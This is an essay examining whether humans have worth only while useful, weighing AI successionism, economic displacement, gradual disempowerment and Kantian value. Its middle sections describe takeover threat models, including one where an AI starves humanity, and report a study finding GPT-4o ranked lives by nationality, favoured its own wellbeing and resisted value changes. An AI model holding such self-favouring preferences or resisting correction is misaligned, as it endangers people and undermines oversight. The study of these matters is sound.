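# Are Humans Worth Preserving Only If Useful? Utilitarian and Social-Darwinist Arguments About AI Futures

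## What the argument claims

Some arguments about the future hold that human beings have a claim to continue only so long as they serve something larger than themselves: an economy, a civilization, the total happiness in the world, the growth of intelligence. The reasoning is much older than computers, and people have turned it against the poor, against colonised peoples and against disabled people. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it, because AI systems may come to do most or all of what others now need humans for. Writers seldom set the argument out whole. In numbered form it runs:

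1. Humans will cease to be useful to the wider world.
2. What is not useful does not survive.
3. What does not survive, or is not useful, has no claim on anyone to keep it.
4. So it is permissible to let humanity go.

Premise 3 contains an "or", and each half yields a different argument. If uselessness alone cancels a claim, premise 2 is unnecessary, because the conclusion follows once humans become useless, whether or not they would have survived. If failure to survive cancels a claim, the conclusion depends on premise 2, and the outcome of a struggle becomes the measure of who deserved to win it. Critics usually call this second kind of reasoning social Darwinism, a disputed label for doctrines that apply struggle and selection to human society as a guide to policy. Hardly anyone has willingly applied the label to themselves. The survival half of the premise is trivially true once a thing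 has perished, because there is nothing left to preserve. Before then, when someone still has a decision to make, it implies that a forecast of death cancels a claim to help, which is not how doctors reason about patients who will die without treatment.

The conclusion comes close to AI successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes successionist ideologies as presenting the replacement of humanity as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable, which combines a value judgement with a forecast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though their position still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity as we know it. Not all successionists rely on usefulness. Those in the journalist Sigal Samuel's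 article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* think that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong even to align them with human values. Samuel met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a successionist gathering and concluded that the view is no longer a fringe one. Their attendance is weak evidence that they agree with it, but it shows that people who build these systems are listening.

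The question is more pressing in late 2026 because premise 1 has begun to look testable. In the experimental market of *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI did better than those of amateur and professional human designers, even when buyers knew which were which. Telling buyers that a human had made a game, or that their money would go to that human, did not raise what they were willing to pay. The designers had expected their games to outsell the AI's. AI has done less well at office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's tasks and judged their work as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements, but that all of their work would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it. Hong (2026), in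 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested newer models, and again none met the standard. But Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

### Three separate claims

The argument conflates a prediction, a view about value and a view about what people may do. The survival claim is the prediction that groups no longer useful to those with power will not survive. The worth claim is the view that the value of a person or group consists in their usefulness. On this view, people have only instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else, like that of a bus ticket. They have no final value, which is value for their own sake. The permission claim is the view that others may abandon, replace or kill those who are not useful.

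Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the commander of a besieged town holds all the grain and gives it only to soldiers and bakers. The survival claim is true there, since everyone else will starve. It does not follow that a starving schoolteacher is worth less than a baker, or that the commander is acting rightly.

An old man in a care home may have outlived his family and be of no use to anyone, yet nurses wash and feed him, and a public pension pays for it. If the survival claim is meant as a general law, he is a counterexample. Even if the worth claim were true and his life therefore had no value, the home still could not put him out on the street, because he paid contributions for forty years in return for a promise of care, and that promise binds whatever anyone thinks of him. In this case, the worth claim would be true and the other two false.

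The permission claim can also stand alone. Some philosophers hold that duties of justice exist only between parties who can gain from cooperating, a theory known as justice as mutual advantage. If they are right, mainlanders may refuse to help islanders who have nothing to trade when their harvest fails. The islanders' lives could still have as much final value as anyone's, and the mainlanders might send grain out of pity, so that the islanders survive. Permission to refuse the islanders grain does not include permission to sink their boats, and neither includes permission to settle the island with other people.

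Published papers also treat the claims separately. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes a version of the survival claim: if AI displaces humanity, it will probably do so "through gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction". The paper treats this as a danger and calls for research into ways of resisting it, so it accepts the forecast but rejects the claim that displacement would be acceptable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that machines can drive down the market value of human labour, but calls it a category error to treat lost wages as evidence of lost human worth. Someone who disagrees has to defend the worth claim directly rather than point to falling wages.

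### The reasoning in debates about AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides some evidence of how often people argue this way. Its later version covers 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme with many guests from the technology world. The researchers used language models to break each guest's statements about AI into a chain of premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or evaluations. Two models did every step independently and a third reconciled their answers. Human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found no invented content.

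The researchers used the chains to compile a catalogue of the causal stories that guests tell. One of them is close to the first half of the numbered argument. In this story, AI matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across broad domains, and humans then no longer contribute anything unique or necessary and become a "biological bottleneck". AI systems can copy themselves and run without help, or are simply the next stage of development, so AI takes the dominant role on Earth and humans end up marginal or obsolete. This is a minority theme. The catalogue lists six speakers and seven chains for it, compared with twelve speakers and fourteen chains for the story in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity.

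The material on jobs contains related chains. Four speakers argued that the economic niches left for humans shrink as machines overtake people in one occupation after another. One argued that capitalism abandons the median individual once that person's labour adds too little to output, and predicted revolution and authoritarian rule. The underlying premise appears most plainly in a chain about sexual technology and the replacement of men: "A group whose primary functions are replicated becomes unnecessary." The chain does not specify to whom the group becomes unnecessary.

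Truong and colleagues place the obsolescence story on the pessimistic side of the debate. The speakers who tell it mostly mean it as a warning, so they hold something like the survival claim without the permission claim. This fits the study's wider finding about disagreements between optimists and pessimists over human extinction. When the researchers looked for the root of each disagreement, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, and 11.1% were evaluations, compared with the 16.6% expected from how often evaluations occur in the chains. Almost everyone in this debate seems to agree that losing humanity would be bad and to disagree about whether it will happen.

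A cautious reader might not put too much weight on that agreement because of the study's method. Speakers left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each speaker was being coherent. (The study's first version put the unstated share of moral premises above 90%, so the figure is sensitive to how one counts.) In the chain for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control, the models supplied the premise that humanity's destruction is bad. That guess is surely right, but when a guest merely remarks that humans will become obsolete, it is harder to know whether the guest regrets this or is indifferent to it. The researchers reply that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months, also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. That is a fair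 reply about those experts, but it leaves open what people outside such circles assume when they go from "obsolete" to "finished" without explaining the step.

### Usefulness, welfare and fitness

Some of the confusion comes from the words "usefulness", "welfare" and "fitness". Usefulness is contribution to some end beyond oneself. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarians count welfare, and in its classic form their moral theory holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare in total. Fitness, in biology, is expected reproductive success in a given environment, not a measure of merit.

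Welfare, usefulness and reproductive fitness can easily occur separately. A childless pensioner who spends contented days fishing has high welfare but no reproductive prospects and no particular use to others. A forced labourer in a mine is useful but wretched. A virus spreading through a city has high fitness but no welfare, and it benefits nobody.

The game designers are a less clear-cut case. They took pride in their games and enjoyed making them, and *Creative destruction* observes that GDP counts the value of the product and the wages but not that satisfaction. If AI made the games, the economy would look richer while the designers lost something they valued. A utilitarian would have to count that loss, though someone who tracks only usefulness would miss it.

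"Utilitarian" is a poor name for the view that useless people do not matter, because utilitarians give full weight to people's contentment whether or not those people are useful. Utilitarians may still favour replacing people with happier beings, but their reason would be the extra happiness, not the people's uselessness.

### Useful to whom, and for what?

To be useful, a thing must benefit someone. The phrase "wider world" in premise 1 doesn't specify who benefits, and whether the premise is true depends on who that is.

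An employer finds a person useful when their work brings in more than it costs. By that measure young children are already useless, and the fear is that AI will make most adults useless too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a "useless class" that will be "unemployable", and warns that a flood of AI labour could push wages below subsistence. Even the best current systems may be some way from causing this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and adds that this standard leaves out most actual jobs. Employers also need customers, so a person who is useless as a worker can still be wanted as a buyer. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a group of forecasts they call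 the "replacement doctrine". In the boldest of these, AI takes over nearly all production, but humans stay in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital.

People are also useful to a state because they pay taxes, fight, staff its offices and obey the law. Machines could take over some of these roles sooner than others. But on any democratic account of government, the state exists for its citizens, so asking whether they are still useful to it gets the relationship backwards.

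Whether humans could become surplus to civilization depends on what "civilization" means. If it means the languages, laws, friendships and music that people carry on among themselves, then humans could no more become surplus to it than players could to a game of football. If it means a stock of knowledge and technology, machines might carry it on without us. Four optimistic speakers in the podcast study took roughly this second view, saying that machines could take Earth's life and the human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died out.

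Whether a superintelligent AI would preserve humans depends on its goals. Twelve speakers told the story of a misaligned superintelligence, which assumes that most possible goals have no place for humans. Three other speakers thought an advanced AI might leave humanity alone or protect it, out of curiosity or lack of interest. In *epistle to the successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) tries to make survival more likely with a letter to future AI systems, which argues from a deliberately non-human-centred position that humanity and its ecosystem might be worth preserving. Such a letter has to appeal to something its reader cares about. That might be a use for humans or a value that humans and machines could share, and only the first would make survival depend on usefulness.

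The universe is the strangest candidate, because unless it has purposes, nothing can be useful to it, including humans and AIs. One podcast guest came close to saying it has purposes, arguing that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by plague because the AI would probably act for a higher purpose and the universe could go on "doing something interesting". It is again unclear to whom this would be interesting if nobody is left to take an interest.

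Whether premise 2 bears on premise 1 also depends on the choice of beneficiary. Uselessness endangers people when the party that has no use for them also controls whether they live. An employer can dismiss a worker, but does not decide whether that worker eats if the state feeds the unemployed. A state or a superintelligent AI might have that power, but the universe does not. Someone who shows that employers will not need humans, and concludes that humans will not survive, has switched beneficiaries. They still need to show that whoever controls whether humans live will see people as an employer does.

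## Does survival depend on being useful?

One can test whether survival depends on being useful without deciding whether that would be acceptable. The evidence comes from animals and people who stopped being useful, and from arguments about how AI would change their situation.

### Horses after the engine

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to the farming news service Southeast AgNet (2026). Farmers had good reason to switch, since tractors finished the work sooner and, in a 1943 study in the South, cut the running cost of some jobs by up to half.

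The decline accelerated. The herd shrank by 44% in the twenty years to 1940, by 46% in the next ten and by 57% in the eight after that. At first it shrank mostly because farmers bred fewer animals. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item of the 1920s, reported that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old while 11% were under four. Slaughter grew later. The number of animals that inspected plants killed for animal food equalled 6% of the herd's decline in 1940 and 49% in 1956, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Many of the remaining animals had little work. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

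But the horse did not die out. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* puts the current number of American horses at 6.65 million. That is roughly double the 1958 count, but the older count covered only farms, so the comparison exaggerates the recovery. Americans now keep horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that Maryland households own nearly 93,000 horses, of which only about 3,100 do traditional work. It credits the industry's success partly to "how horses tug at the human heart".

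Someone who believes the survival claim can answer that horses found a new use as entertainment, but this makes the claim nearly empty. If being loved is a use, then anything that anybody wants to keep is useful, and the claim means only that things survive when someone with power wants them to. It is a real prediction only if usefulness means something narrower, such as doing work that somebody would otherwise have to pay for. Horses support that version fairly well, since their population fell by about seven-eighths when their work disappeared.

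People differ from horses in ways that may weaken the comparison. Unlike horses, people can own land, vote, sue and have children without an employer's permission. For now they also own the machines, whereas horses belonged to the farmers who bought the tractors. The comparison becomes more worrying the more people lose these advantages.

### Why trade might not pay a living wage

Economists usually cite comparative advantage in reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each does the work it is relatively best at and trades for the rest. The principle is correct, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, and a person could still earn too little from that trade to survive.

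Suppose an AI does an hour's work for 50 cents and a person needs $2 an hour to live. If the two are equally good at the job, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Now suppose the AI is better at everything. In an hour it can translate twenty pages or settle two customer complaints, while a person can translate one page or settle one complaint. The AI gives up ten pages of translation for each complaint it settles, while the person gives up only one, so the person should handle complaints. At 50 cents an hour, the AI settles a complaint for 25 cents. A person who charges 24 cents will find customers and earn almost ten times what translation would have paid (2.5 cents a page), but still less than an eighth of what they need to live.

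England's horses were in this position. The economic historian Gregory Clark counts 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that there was always some wage at which they could all have kept their jobs, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed" (reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

The example depends on buyers being able to get as much AI labour as they want at 50 cents an hour. If chips or electricity were so scarce that an hour of AI work cost $10, settling a complaint by AI would cost $5, and a person could charge nearly that much and live well. Wages therefore depend on how scarce AI labour remains as well as how good it is. The cost of living could also change. AI might make food and housing so cheap that 24 cents an hour was enough to live on, or AI businesses might bid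 up the price of land and energy until even $2 was too little.

### What oil states suggest

Children and pensioners already live largely on what others provide, and a government could tax AI to support everyone that way. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that it would have little incentive to do so. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can vote a government out or overthrow it. A state that relies on taxes gains from schools, roads, fair courts and a safety net because these make its citizens more productive. Once AI does the work, the return on such spending disappears. Drago and Laine think this threatens even the jobs that people would always want a human to do. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but a state that no longer needs a skilled workforce has less reason to pay for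 schools.

Drago and Laine base their model on rentier states, which are funded by a resource such as oil instead of by taxes on their citizens' work. Oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway. By comparison, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of ordinary states starts to look like that of oil states.

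But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

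Usefulness does not explain this difference, because neither ruler needed a productive population to grow rich. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt bought their people off with welfare. Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, had been a stable democracy for decades before anyone found oil there. People in both countries had some power over their rulers, since Norwegians could vote and Omanis could rebel, and this power seems to have mattered more than their usefulness.

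Equatorial Guinea is also weaker support for the survival claim than it first appears, because its population grew even though the government neglected its people and many of their children died. Oil states are good evidence that governments neglect people they do not need, but not that such people disappear.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil's owners have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need people to drill for it, guard it and administer the proceeds. AI does not run out, and with robots it could do those jobs too. Drago and Laine also don't think Oman's way out would still work, because surveillance could expose a revolt before it began and cheap autonomous drones could defeat it.

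The analogy is weak where it treats AI companies as landlords collecting rent. An oil field holds the same amount of oil whatever its owner's rivals do, but an AI company's competitors keep releasing better or cheaper products. Competition might leave AI companies with thin profits and states with little to tax. This wouldn't help workers, because their wages would fall along with the price of AI.

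### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from public revenue to culture and government, without assuming that any AI tries to seize power. It points out that people keep an economy or a state working in their interest partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But economies and states also serve people without anyone intending it, because they cannot run without people's work, taxes and obedience. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has taken about 60% for over a century, so people mostly make things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended protection is easy to underrate because no one has ever seen an economy without it.

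"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that competition will reduce institutions' need for people. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments hand administration and defence to AI for fear of falling behind other governments. As people and employers see automation coming, they stop investing in the skills it will replace, which makes it come sooner. State support for everyone who has lost a job can backfire too, because the state no longer depends on their taxes while they depend on it for everything.

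The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because suppliers stop making things that only humans buy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who similarly distinguishes between people whom AI dominates, people who can no longer get what they want, and people who merely no longer determine humanity's future and might still live very well.

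Only absolute disempowerment would support the claim that survival depends on being useful, and the step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that extinction is plausible because humans would lose influence globally and permanently, and because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources. But keeping people alive takes far fewer resources than letting them flourish, and the share needed would shrink as the economy grew. Even then, whether people received that share would depend on someone with power wanting them to have it.

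*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios on different grounds, pointing out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption may be wrong, since mass unemployment could cut the consumer spending that pays for AI, and angry voters or strikers could halt its development. Such an interruption would also count against the computer scientist Richard Sutton's stronger claim that succession by AI is inevitable. But it would have to come while voters and strikers still had something to withhold.

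### What use would a superintelligence have for people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building a vastly superior AI would lead to human extinction, reject the hope that it would keep humans around because it found them useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." A human and a chess program playing as a team beat a human alone but lose to the program alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. Even if a superintelligence valued a range of opinions, it could get a wider range, for less energy, by designing many different AI minds.

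Yudkowsky and Soares's longer piece, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, describes an AI that cares about symmetry. Humans are symmetrical, and they make a lot of wheels. But the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a person, or into a factory that made wheels faster. Even if only humans fit its idea of symmetry, it would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies with as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with egg farming. Hens are useful because people have no better way to get eggs, and this has led farmers to breed them for output and keep many of them in miserable conditions.

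The hens are an awkward case for anyone who takes comfort in the reverse of the survival claim, that useful beings will survive. Being useful kept hens in existence in enormous numbers, but it did not give them good lives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that pressure from people who care about hens as well as eggs has improved their treatment. They accept that an AI could treat people well because it cared about them directly, at least a little.

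Their argument against relying on usefulness as a safeguard is convincing, but it does not show on its own that an AI would get rid of people. Plenty of inefficient things persist when nobody gains much by removing them. To conclude that an AI would remove people, one must also assume that it would want the land, energy or matter they use, or would see them as a threat.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that people would compete little with AI for resources and would be useful to it. People need little energy by the standards of an advanced civilisation, and AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet. Stock also considers people excellent servants whose labour is cheap. He points out that they already mine the metals AI needs and work late into the night building its power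 stations and chip factories.

The point about servants is true today, but it won't always be. Stock imagines how an AI could dispose of humanity if it wished. People first spend a century training robots to do everything that humans now do. The AI then switches itself off, waits while the helpless population starves, and restarts. Stock thinks this is unlikely, but by the time the AI could carry out the plan, it would no longer need the servants, and their safety would depend entirely on its having no reason to want them gone.

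### People who survive without being useful

Nurses look after an old man in a care home even though he is of no use to anyone, which counts against the claim that survival always depends on being useful. Usefulness over a lifetime could explain some of this care, since pensioners used to work and babies will one day. But it can't explain why families and hospitals also look after a child with a fatal illness, or someone born with a disability so severe that they will never work. Whether these people are owed care is a separate question, which theories that tie rights to contribution address.

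Some archaeologists trace this care back at least to the Neanderthals. Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man found in a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, had survived a blow to the face that probably blinded one eye. He had lost part of a withered right arm, walked with a limp, and was probably hard of hearing, yet he lived to about forty or beyond, old for a Neanderthal. Romito 2, an adolescent who died in southern Italy around 12,000 years ago, had a form of dwarfism and stood little more than a metre tall in a community of hunter-gatherers. The usual interpretation is that neither could have lived so long unless others had shared food with them and helped them move about.

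The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler challenged that reading in 1991. A healed injury does not show what the person did afterwards. Someone with one good arm can mind children, prepare food or keep watch, so we should not assume that a disabled person contributed nothing. Survival alone also does not show why others helped. Wild apes and monkeys sometimes live for years with serious injuries and no evident nursing. Other researchers, notably the archaeologist Lorna Tilley, answer that we can infer from a particular disability what help the person must have needed, such as feeding or turning in bed. This method is persuasive for people who were paralysed but less decisive for Shanidar 1, who could walk.

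These cases have limited bearing on AI. If Shanidar 1 did useful work, he is not a counterexample to the claim that survival depends on being useful. If he did not, the people who fed him were companions who had probably known him before some of his injuries and could have suffered the same accidents. Modern welfare is similar, since the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old and everyone who votes on the care of children was once a child. AI systems have no childhood or old age, so any concern they had for people would need another source.

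### Who enforces the protection?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the law could protect people who are no longer useful. Few people need retirees' labour, and younger people could easily overpower them and take their savings. Hanson argues that retirees are safe because everyone's savings depend on the same property rules, and robbing one group of owners would make the others nervous. Humans could retire in the same way among much more capable machines, so long as the machines relied on a shared legal system to deal with one another. They might be very rich, since even 1% of an economy that had grown a hundredfold would equal everything the economy produces today.

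This is the best general reply to the survival claim because it explains why the powerful might leave useless people alone even without caring about them. It does less for people who own nothing. Many adults have few savings, and property law would help them only if someone transferred property to them. The reply also assumes that those with power would see an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

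The removal of the Cherokee is a discouraging precedent. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and the president did not enforce it, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west on a march that killed thousands. The settlers who took the land did not fear for their own titles, because everybody understood that the exception to property rights applied only to the Cherokee. AI systems, or the people who own them, could likewise respect property rights among themselves while denying them to everyone else.

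Animals protected by law still depend on the continuing goodwill of those in charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the almost completed Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a small fish with no commercial value. The next year Congress exempted the dam, and the valley was flooded. The species survives because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers. It had no power of its own, but enough people with power cared about it to save it, even though a majority in Congress preferred the dam.

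People have so far also been protected because governments need people to enforce their orders. Kulveit and colleagues stress that police officers and soldiers come from the population they control and can refuse to fire on it, and that judges and officials use their own discretion in applying the law. A government that goes too far also risks an uprising. If AI systems did the policing, fighting and judging, a government could strip people of their property or their vote without anyone's cooperation. Laws against this might still exist, but they would protect people only if someone wanted to enforce them.

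### Would AI systems care?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A mother and her baby are the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby is of no use to her in the ordinary sense, but she cares for it anyway. Care can therefore protect someone who isn't useful, but this leaves open how to build a machine that cares. Evolution gave mothers their attachment over millions of years in which babies carried their mothers' genes, and nothing comparable ties an AI to the people who use it.

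In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined what present AI systems appear to value by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. One choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving the files of an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. The models had to answer with only A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options in case a model simply preferred one letter.

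They used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They treated an outcome's value as varying around an average μ with variance σ², so the chance of the model choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the gap into a probability. No set of averages would predict haphazard choices well, but the estimates closely fitted the larger models' choices. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z, and z over x) less than 1% of the time.

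The researchers compared lives by varying the number at stake and fitting a curve of the form U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b differ from group to group. This let them calculate how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States. When the researchers measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

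These rankings are hardly reassuring, but if they reflect values at all, GPT-4o's values do not appear to be based on usefulness. The United States has the highest output per head of the four countries, and its people came last.

The tenfold figures deserve caution because the formula magnifies small differences. If two groups share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. On a scale where values run from about −3 to 3, and with an illustrative a of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one. Half that difference gives about three to one. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, wording, punctuation and answer labels, and added long stretches of unrelated computer code to the prompt, and the models' values stayed highly correlated throughout. But a correlation across a varied list of outcomes can stay high while the small gaps between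 nationalities shift enough to change an exchange rate greatly.

The forced choice also gives a model no way to answer that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference tended to pick the same letter, A for GPT-4o and B for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they averaged over both orders of the options to count this as a tie. Averaging corrects for complete indifference, but not for a slight leaning that the model would override if it could explain its answer, and a slight leaning is enough to produce a lopsided rate. It is also unclear what a year of healthy life could mean for GPT-4o, so its apparent selfishness may partly reflect an odd question.

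How much such preferences affect behaviour is also uncertain. When models could answer freely, for instance by naming the one painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their own top-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI power through force, but they were more averse than smaller ones to having their values changed. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Developers have trained the systems of late 2026 differently, so the exchange rates are no guide to them.

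Developers can change such preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which they built by having another AI play people drawn from US census records. On questions it had not seen in training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before. If powerful AI systems ever decide who lives, the people who train them may affect the outcome more than anyone's usefulness does. Those people would still have to make the training hold in far more capable systems.

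## Is a person's worth a matter of usefulness?

A powerful AI trained to protect everyone would keep people alive, but that would not settle whether they were worth protecting. Someone who thinks people's value consists in their usefulness could call the protection a waste of resources. An old difficulty with this view is that a useful thing must be useful for something else.

### The use of use

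The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs his health for his job, the job for money and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that a chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so something must be desirable for its own sake.

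Hume is describing what people desire, but similar reasoning applies to what is valuable:

1. Something with only instrumental value gets that value from whatever it is a means to.
2. If that end also has only instrumental value, it gets its value from some further end.
3. If everything has only instrumental value, nothing in the chain has any value of its own to pass back.
4. In that case nothing has value, even as a means.
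5. So if anything is valuable as a means, something has final value.

A thing can get its worth from being useful to something else, but only if something in the chain has worth of its own. Adding more useful things to the chain doesn't supply that worth, and neither does arranging them in a circle where each is useful to the next.

One could accept step 4 and conclude that nothing has any value. That is consistent, but it doesn't support the worth claim, since a useless person would then be worth no less than a useful one. Other critics attack the idea of final value. The pragmatist John Dewey pointed out that an end in one setting is a means in another, so nobody can draw up a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value depends on something else, because we could never know that a thing had value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic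 vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) replies that a thing can have both kinds of value, as a holiday does if it is enjoyable and makes someone work better afterwards. It adds that even if we couldn't know whether anything has final value, it wouldn't follow that nothing does.

In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt illustrates the same problem with a carpenter's chair. The chair is the end of the carpenter's work, but once finished it is useful only as a means to something else, such as comfort or a sale. People who judged everything this way would do everything "in order to" get something else and nothing "for the sake of" anything. Arendt repeats a question that the German writer Gotthold Lessing put to the utilitarians of his time: "And what is the use of use?" She thinks it has no answer, but classical utilitarians answer that useful things serve happiness, which needs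 no further use. Lessing's question defeats only views that make usefulness itself the highest standard, including the claim that a person's worth depends on usefulness when it doesn't specify what people should be useful for.

If the worth claim does name an end, the regress cannot refute it. If the end is the economy, the chain soon leads back to people, because an economy makes things for somebody to use. If the end is knowledge or the growth of intelligence, the chain may not lead back to people. The philosopher William Frankena compiled a long list of things supposedly good for their own sake, including consciousness, knowledge, beauty, love and adventure, but persons are not on it. Someone could hold without contradiction that knowledge is the final end, that people matter only as means to it, and that machines are now the better means. The regress shows that if anything is useful,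 something has final value, but showing that humans have it takes a separate argument.

Arendt warns against ending the chain of means and ends by declaring humans the only end in itself. Everything else would then become raw material for them, and even the wind would matter only when they wanted warmth or refreshment. But ending the chain requires at least one thing that is valuable for its own sake, and there can be more than one, so people can have this value without being the only things that do.

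### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* gives the best-known argument that people have final value. Kant reasons that the things we want have worth only because we want them, so shoes would be worthless if nobody needed any. But each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, on the same rational ground as every other. Kant concludes that all rational beings are ends for everyone.

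The weak point is the move from how each person regards himself to how he must regard others. A man can treat his own life as an end without conceding that his neighbour's is one too. Kant calls this step a postulate here and promises to justify it later in the book. Christine Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, discusses a "rationalist" account that might help. On this account, an end is good because someone has rationally chosen it, so anyone who thinks their own ends are worth pursuing must value the capacity for rational choice wherever it occurs. A critic can answer that something can confer a quality without having it, just as a dog show judge can award first prize without being eligible for it.

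Kant's distinction between price and dignity is useful even to people who reject this argument. Something equivalent can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity. Kant says that skill and industry in labour have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have what he calls an affective price, because people enjoy them even when they don't need them. He ascribes dignity only to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. On this view, AI could make human labour and wit almost worthless on the market without affecting anyone's dignity.

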